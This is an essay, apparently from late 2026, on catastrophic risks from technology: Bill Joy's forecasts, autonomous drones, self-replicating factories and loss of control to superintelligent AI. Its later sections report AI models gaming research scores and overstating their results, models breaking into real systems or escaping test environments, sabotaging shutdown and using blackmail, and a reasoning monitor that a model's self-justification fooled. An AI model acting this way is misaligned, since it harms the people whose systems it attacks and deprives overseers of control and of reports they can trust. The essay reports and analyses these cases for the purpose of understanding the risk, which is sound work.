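John Seely Brown, the director of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had overlooked people's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and two famous accidents greatly slowed the industry's growth. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them.

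Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Joy went from mentioning a short protein-like molecule that helps to make copies of itself to worrying about self-copying robots, though an enormous number of difficult steps lie between the two. Governments and the public would have a chance to intervene at each step. A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts, and on this view Joy's essay was part of society's response.

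The ozone treaty and the retreat from mirror bacteria support this reply better than Brown and Duguid's own examples do. While protesters were holding back nuclear power stations, governments built up huge stocks of nuclear weapons. Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on about 200 million hectares, more than four times the area in 2000. Public pressure works best on companies that need customers. It does much less to restrain secret weapons programs or lone attackers, who were a large part of Joy's worry. It also takes time. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty, and there might be less time to stop a self-copying machine.

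### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy gave rough dates for several of his expectations, so it is possible to check them.

| Joy's forecast in 2000 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Molecular electronics, with single molecules as circuit parts, enormously profitable by 2010 | Wrong: commercial chips still use silicon transistors |
| The breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" by 2020 | Wrong: nobody has built one |
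| Computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 by 2030 | Slightly behind schedule |
| Human-level computing power, and possibly an intelligent robot, by 2030 | On course for software, less clear for robots |

A good PC in 2000 could do between one and four billion calculations per second, and a top graphics card now does about 100 trillion. That is 25,000 to 100,000 times as many, while steady growth toward the millionfold increase Joy predicted would have reached about 160,000 times by now. Joy was nearly right about the speed, but he wrongly expected molecular electronics to take over when silicon reached its limits.

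Brown and Duguid rightly said that useful nanomachines were probably decades away, but they underestimated AI. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. AI programs now hold fluent conversations, write software and do original mathematics, although robots still struggle with physical tasks that a child finds easy.

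Joy thought it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that makes copies of itself. Any computer can copy software, but a robot needs motors, chips and metal parts from many different factories, so intelligence alone does not enable it to reproduce. Joy's expectation that knowledge would be enough has also held up poorly for AI, the technology he judged most accurately, because training the most powerful models takes data centers that cost billions of dollars. Only a few companies and governments can afford them. But a finished model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them and run the model on far less hardware than it took to train.

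## Robots: autonomous weapons and machines that build machines

A robot lets a computer program act in the physical world. Armed robots could let a few people kill on a huge scale, and robots that build robots could let a hostile AI do without human workers. Drones in Ukraine already steer themselves into targets that people have chosen. But no factory can make all the parts of its own machines, and most humanoid robots still do little useful work.

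The word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labor), and the popular image of a robot revolt both come from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh rather than metal. They replace human workers and soldiers, then rise up and kill everyone except one man. They then discover that they cannot make more robots, because a character has burned the instructions. Real robots could not replace themselves either if all humans died, because people still run the mines, factories and power stations that robots depend on.

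### Armed robots in 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. A few such weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into enemy radars when it detects their signals. People are harder to identify because they give off no such signal.

Most armed drones in Ukraine do not meet this definition. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes a common method called target lock. The operator marks a target on a video screen, and the drone's software follows it and steers the last stretch, even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that such guidance raises the hit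 rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One company sells the equipment for $50 to $100 per drone. Drones that people steer all the way still cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time, captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The machines did not necessarily make the decisions, since people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation in December 2024.

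The institute found no weapon in Ukraine that searched for, chose and attacked targets entirely on its own, but some come close. *Without GPS and constant communication* (UNN, 2026) describes drones that an operator guides to an area and that look for a target on their own if they lose contact. Such a drone makes the final choice of target, so it is an autonomous weapon even though a person picked the area. An expert told UNN that an error during a 200-kilometer flight without an operator could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians. This risk gives armies their own reason to keep people in control.

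### Could one person launch an army?

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and hopes autonomy will let one person operate many drones at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that if weapons need no supervision, the number one person can launch depends only on how many that person can obtain.

Massacres have usually required many willing killers. At least half a million people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and by one estimate about 200,000 people took part in the killing. A million small attack drones at $500 each would cost half a billion dollars, which many governments could afford, and Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024. If three quarters of the million drones each killed one person, 750,000 people would die. Image recognition could help select victims by face or clothing. With such weapons, a small group in control of a state could plausibly kill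 on this scale within a few years, but terrorists would struggle to buy so many drones and explosives unnoticed.

Killing all 8.3 billion people one at a time this way would take about 11 billion drones, assuming the same hit rate. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. At that rate, making 11 billion would take almost 700 years. They think it would be very hard to reach a billion drones a year by the end of 2030, even after a huge surge in demand, and at that rate making 11 billion would still take 11 years. Larger warheads could kill several people at once, but survivors would scatter, hide and attack the factories.

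Range is another obstacle. A small battery-powered drone typically flies for less than an hour, so someone has to bring it close to its victims. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Trucks could also carry drones into a city, but not to every mountain village and island.

Jamming is less effective against self-steering drones, but other defenses remain. Ukraine has a network of microphones that recognizes drones by their sound up to 4.8 kilometers away. Each station costs about $500, and together they cover roughly 20,000 square kilometers. Nets, interceptor drones and solid walls also work against small drones.

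Autonomous weapons might do more lasting harm by keeping a government in power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated economy could produce an enormous arsenal without defense workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use it. A dictator with such an arsenal would have less to fear from a mutiny or a popular uprising. If the regime could also hold off foreign rivals and survive its leader's death, the result might be the inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. For now, though, armed robots need large human crews to repair, load and launch them, and those crews can refuse orders.

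### Fourteen years of talks

In 2017, Elon Musk and 115 other experts called for a ban on autonomous weapons (Dellot, *Robots may well pose an existential threat*). Governments had been discussing the subject for several years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising to make it binding.

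Decisions under this convention require consensus, so a single country can block them. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties against land mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, but many other countries gave up the weapons.

Inspectors can see whether a country has destroyed its land mines, but autonomous weapons would be harder to check. A remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. A limit on the number of small armed drones might be easier to verify than a limit on their autonomy, but it would also restrict weapons that Ukraine and Russia now use every day.

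### A machine that builds itself

The production figures above assume that people run the factories. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, the number of workers would no longer limit output.

In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. He imagined one floating among spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the process. The machine picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and throws it back if it isn't the one needed. Once it has joined all the right parts, it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

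Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a plain pattern to copy. The copying step answers the old objection that a machine would need a full description of itself to build a duplicate, and that this would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Living cells use DNA in much the same two ways.

Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but he assumed that his machine had "a practically unlimited supply" of parts (quoted in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). A real robot would need a source of parts.

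A NASA team studied that problem in the summer of 1980. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where robots would dig up soil, extract metals from it and build more machinery. The central difficulty, which the team called "closure", was whether the factory could supply every material, part and assembly technique it needed. NASA never built the factory.

Partial closure does not make a factory independent. Suppose a 100-ton factory copies itself in a year and makes 96 percent of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tons of parts from Earth. After ten years of doubling there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 new ones have required 4,092 tons of imports. Annual imports double along with the number of factories, and growth stops if the supplier stops sending them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) concludes that robots in a space settlement could install solar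 arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they could make the hardest parts, the active components inside them.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how closure might come about on Earth. At first, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Next, robots replace the workers, and the system of factories and robots copies itself about once a year. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, though this depends on a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has built.

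Binder reached a similar figure with a different method, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested nearly everything it produced, output would double in about a year, or somewhat less than two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy reinvests much less, partly because extra factories are useless without workers to run them.

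The time needed to grow from N₀ robots to N, if the number doubles every T years, is:

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

Growing from 100,000 capable robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. That would take a little over 13 years if the number of robots doubled every year, under 7 years if it doubled every six months, and almost 27 years if it doubled every two years. Robots would be a small part of the economy for most of that time, and about half of the billion would be built during the final doubling.

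The estimates by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder agree, but both assume that AI can already do the thinking in every job and that robots can do the handling. The tables list what factories buy, so they can't show whether a machine could do the work inside them. Binder also expects a slow start. Even if human-level AI arrived today, the whole economy would need several years to double, because it has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build more.

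Durability also matters, because a population of robots, like an infectious disease, grows only if each robot produces more than one successor before it wears out. If a robot's share of the work yields one new robot a year, a robot that lasts five years produces five successors, but if robots wear out in a month, each produces only a twelfth of a successor and the population collapses.

Factories already use robots to make robots. The Japanese company Fanuc opened such a plant in the early 1980s, but people looked after the machines and the plant depended on outside suppliers. Modern factories are still far from making everything they would need to reproduce themselves. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes at its joints, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they expect that limit to rise. *Securing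 the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) points out that robots assembled by American companies still rely largely on foreign motors, sensors and wiring. Advanced chips would be even harder for a robot factory to make, because they come from a few extremely complex plants, mostly in Taiwan.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Companies now make humanoid robots in the tens of thousands, but estimates differ. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* cites a research firm's figure of 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report's claim that China alone shipped over 40,000. The firms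 may differ on what counts as a humanoid or a shipment. Whichever figure is right, the total is growing fast but is still tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

Denain and Rivière found that companies bought most of the humanoid robots shipped for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. In one of the better trials, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. That is more than one part a minute, but only about 26 hours of work a week, and loading parts is a narrow job. Some leading models run for about four hours on a battery.

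AI is improving robot control faster than engineers are improving robot hands. Binder notes that language models now operate robot arms and fly drones, and that systems trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble boxes. In 2025, the company Andon Labs let language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asked them to help deliver butter. The best model succeeded at 40 percent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot managed 95 percent. In another experiment that year, Anthropic asked two teams of employees who were not robotics experts to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team that could use Anthropic's Claude model completed seven of eight tasks and worked about twice as fast as the other team, which completed six. Both results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

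### "A new mechanical life form"

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, worries about Musk's plan for an army of robots that build more robots. In an interview that Scripps News published in September 2026, Soares said that robots able to build factories and energy infrastructure would be "in some sense a new mechanical life form". People might then pass, without noticing, the point after which they could no longer turn the AI off.

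Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is far from that point. In January 2025 Musk said the company would build 10,000 that year, but a year later it had only several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. Early production began in 2026 on a line meant to eventually build a million robots a year. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk now expects the first deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027. The hands, gears and AI still need work, and Tesla still has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

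These delays are good evidence against Musk's dates but weaker evidence against Soares's argument, which was about what would follow if such robots existed. Chinese companies have moved faster than Tesla. The Shanghai company AgiBot alone shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

The comparison with life is misleading in one respect. A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple nutrients, whereas robots would need an entire industrial economy to reproduce. Its power stations and chip plants could not move or hide, so people would have targets to attack if the robots turned against them. But Soares may be right that nobody would notice the point of no return. Companies would automate one job after another because it was profitable, and nothing would alert people when the last essential human job disappeared.

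### Could AI keep itself running without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could survive and grow after every human had died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra estimates that such a population could plausibly exist within five to ten years. In a later debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than half. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his best guess was fifty years.

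In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human bodies, because a human hand has a fine sense of touch and heals when cut, while a robot with a worn elbow motor may have to go back to the factory. Lee also points out that simple delivery robots worked well six years ago but still are not everywhere.

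Lee's other argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but never write down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming makes Cotra's view of AI's intelligence more believable, but it is much weaker evidence about repairs, where each experiment takes time and can break expensive equipment.

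The last few jobs that need people matter much more for machines' independence than for economic growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of human workers. This assumes the workers are alive and willing. An economy that is 95 percent automated would still fail without them, and Lee expects the remaining jobs to be scattered across the world, in mines, in forests and on telephone poles.

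Machines would therefore become independent of people gradually. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to sustain itself by bribing or threatening a small group of people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) also predicts that machines will gradually depend less on people as more of the supply chain is automated.

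For now, this dependence gives an AI that wants to survive a strong reason not to kill everyone, since most power stations would stop within days or weeks without people to look after them. It does not protect against an AI that misjudges how much it needs people, or one whose aims do not require it to survive.

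## Superintelligent AI beyond human control

Some researchers fear that a superintelligence would pursue aims nobody intended and that people would be unable to stop it. As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI models now solve famous mathematical problems and do part of the work of AI research, and in 2026 several broke into real computer systems during tests. Researchers can therefore check parts of the argument against evidence, though they disagree about how much they can learn from today's models about far more capable ones.

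### The argument in five premises

The argument concerns misalignment, so it doesn't require anyone to want a disaster. It has five premises:

1. AI can exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Progress has to continue past the human level, but it does not have to be sudden.
2. Training produces an AI's aims, and developers cannot specify them exactly. The errors have to be serious, and they have to survive testing.
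3. An AI can pursue almost any aim better if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down. This applies only to an AI that plans ahead to bring about results in the world.
4. The more capable side wins a conflict. The AI's advantage has to outweigh humanity's head start, which includes control of the power stations.
5. Companies and states are racing to build such AI. The pressure has to be strong enough that somebody goes ahead before anyone can get the aims right.

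If all five hold, people will probably lose control to a machine that has no reason to give it back. That could permanently ruin humanity's future even if the machine killed nobody. Extinction would also require a physical means of killing everyone.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. In a radio talk that year, he mentioned keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He gave no detailed account of why a machine would resist.

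In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, but he did not explain how to make it docile.

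The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 explained why a machine might resist human control. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. He also argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, protecting the goal from change and acquiring resources. A machine that makes paperclips might therefore act against people without being hostile to them, because they could switch it off and their factories contain metal it could use.

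Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares adapted the argument to modern AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, so whatever aims it ends up with are a by-product and not goals the engineers wrote in. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They also think developers get only one real attempt, because a method can work on every AI too weak to take over and then fail on the first one that is strong enough. They conclude that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's.

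### Can AI outdo people at research?

The first premise looks far stronger than it did a few years ago. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing on each. A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly nine decades, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

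Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Skill at AI research matters more for Good's feedback loop, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, as the fuller breakdown in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows:

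| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who did the first, largest stage of training said that people came up with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

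The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also overstated the quality and originality of their methods in their write-ups.

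AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a second test with a similar outcome, in which agents spent up to six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

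These failures are compatible with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI counted bounded tasks that somebody had already judged worth doing, while the outside testers asked for entire projects. Agents can evidently do much of the work of research, but in these tests they were bad at deciding what work was worth doing. The gap may be closing, as GPT-6 Astra later did best on Epoch's task, though it already knew the human method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

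### Will growth in capability slow down?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that Good's loop would lead to an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. For example, by one estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process can also run only as fast as its slowest essential step, which in AI research may be the experiments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts Thorstad's paper among the strongest criticisms of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

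A simple model shows what is at stake. Let one unit of improvement in AI make possible k further units, which in turn make possible k² more, and so on. The total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By that estimate, k in this model is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback turns each unit of progress into 1.11 to 1.25 units, which is useful but far from an explosion.

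But k will grow if agents take over the parts of research they now do badly, and Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if k stayed low, the first premise would hold, because people also improve AI. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion. Slower growth would mainly help by giving people more time to find and correct bad aims.

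The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that language models are very limited and will not lead to humanlike intelligence. He said so in a lecture in Paris in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*. He is instead building systems that learn how the physical world works. His view is a reason to doubt short timelines, but the recent mathematical results make the limits he describes less plausible. If his own systems succeed, they will satisfy the first premise in another way.

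### What training produces

Developers can only reward behavior they can score, and the score never exactly matches what they want. The repeated experiments in Epoch's test are a mild example, since they raised the score without improving the method.

Training a model on one narrow task can also have unintended effects on much of its other behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers, including that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code.

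The most detailed evidence from outside the laboratory is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real security company's database. While doing this, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

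Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, before it had studied the models' reasoning in depth, and attributed the attacks largely to a sincere mistake. For the later assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had recklessly pursued its task despite the risk of harm.

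The other models had different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized. An internal research model concluded it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the exercise.

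Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it has agreed to let the testing organization METR investigate independently.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. In July 2026 it disclosed what became known as the Hugging Face incident, in which several of its models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and struggled to stay within its authorized tasks.

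This evidence strongly supports the claim that developers cannot specify a model's aims exactly. It gives weaker support to the claim that the errors would be catastrophic in a superintelligence. Mythos 5 was working to complete the exercise its testers had set, not to take over the world. But a far more capable system could do enormous damage if it pursued even ordinary tasks just as recklessly.

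### Would a machine resist being switched off?

The basic math behind instrumental convergence is simple. If an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others, a goal that ranked the ten outcomes at random would put shutdown first only one time in ten. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in a broad class of simplified environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals.

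Their theorem applies to perfect planners and gives all possible goals equal weight. Real developers do not pick goals at random, and they can train a model to accept shutdown. The theorem therefore shows that developers have to work to achieve safe shutdown, but it does not show that they will fail.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI models resist human control. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it was solving a series of problems, but the model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that this kind of resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the work. The model had apparently been following the wrong instruction rather than trying to survive.

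Anthropic's results from the same year are harder to explain away. The company placed models from several developers in a fictional firm and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of runs. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and models in real use have since behaved differently. In some of the 2026 incidents, for example, Claude tried to stop its own task.

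According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun thinks the worry about superintelligent AI is confused because the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has nothing to do with intelligence. Humans evolved in groups where status helped them survive and reproduce, and machines did not.

That is a good answer to stories in which robots resent their masters, but not to Bostrom's paperclip maker, which resists shutdown only because it can't make paperclips while it is off. Language models also learn from text written by people with many drives, and may imitate those drives. LeCun proposes building machines around explicit objectives, including guardrails they cannot violate. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can specify the guardrails well enough.

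A machine might accept shutdown if it were unsure what people wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analyzed this possibility in 2016. Let U be the value to a person of something the machine plans to do, with shutdown worth 0. The machine can act at once, or it can wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

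Here E means the average over all possibilities, weighted by the probability the machine assigns to each. Suppose it assigns an 80 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. On average, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 because the person will block the plan if it is bad.

The advantage disappears if the machine is certain of its judgment, and it can become a disadvantage if people often make mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to give a large AI model this sort of doubt and make sure it lasts. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model showed the opposite tendency and resolved its uncertainty by carrying on.

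### Is intelligence the same as power?

The most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful. Presidents and generals depend on money, allies and loyal subordinates. Nor can any amount of thought replace an experiment that takes a year. On this view, a superintelligence in a data center would have great intelligence but little power to take control.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the right comparison is between humans and chimpanzees, not between one person and another. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are stronger, because humans can plan, cooperate and invent. AI would also have advantages that no human genius has, since it could copy itself and work on thousands of projects at once. It could earn money or persuade people to act on its behalf.

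Board games illustrate both positions. No human can now beat the best chess programs in an even game, and a spectator who can't predict any of the program's moves can still be confident that it will win. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen, however, should usually win a slow game. A system that is superhuman overall can also have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human champion by using a flaw that another computer had found.

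Humanity currently has several advantages over AI, including control of the power supply and the chip factories and the ability to cut off a data center. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. A conflict today would therefore heavily favor humanity. The fourth premise becomes more plausible if people first give up that advantage by connecting AI to weapons, factories and government, and a patient machine would have good reason to wait until they did.

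### The race to build it

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China carries three dangers: a rival may win, the competition may start a war, and everyone may lose control of the AI. They cite a US commission's 2024 proposal for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that can match people at most mental work. They add that China does not yet seem intent on racing. For now, competition between American companies may be the stronger pressure.

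In a mathematical model of such a race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team gain speed by neglecting safety. The danger grew with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It could also grow when the teams knew how far ahead or behind they were, because a team that is just behind has the most to gain from neglecting safety. OpenAI supports proposals that companies publish their progress in automating research. Publication would help governments and the public oversee the companies, but it could also make the companies race harder by showing them how close they are to their rivals.

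Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although the company says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The race is real, but OpenAI is not thinking only of speed, or it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

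### Can alignment methods keep pace?

Developers are getting better at correcting the faults they know about. Anthropic tested several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning. OpenAI says documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026.

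Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and the company could find no single cause in the training. It also tried a monitor that reads models' written reasoning to detect sabotage and reckless behavior. This monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behavior.

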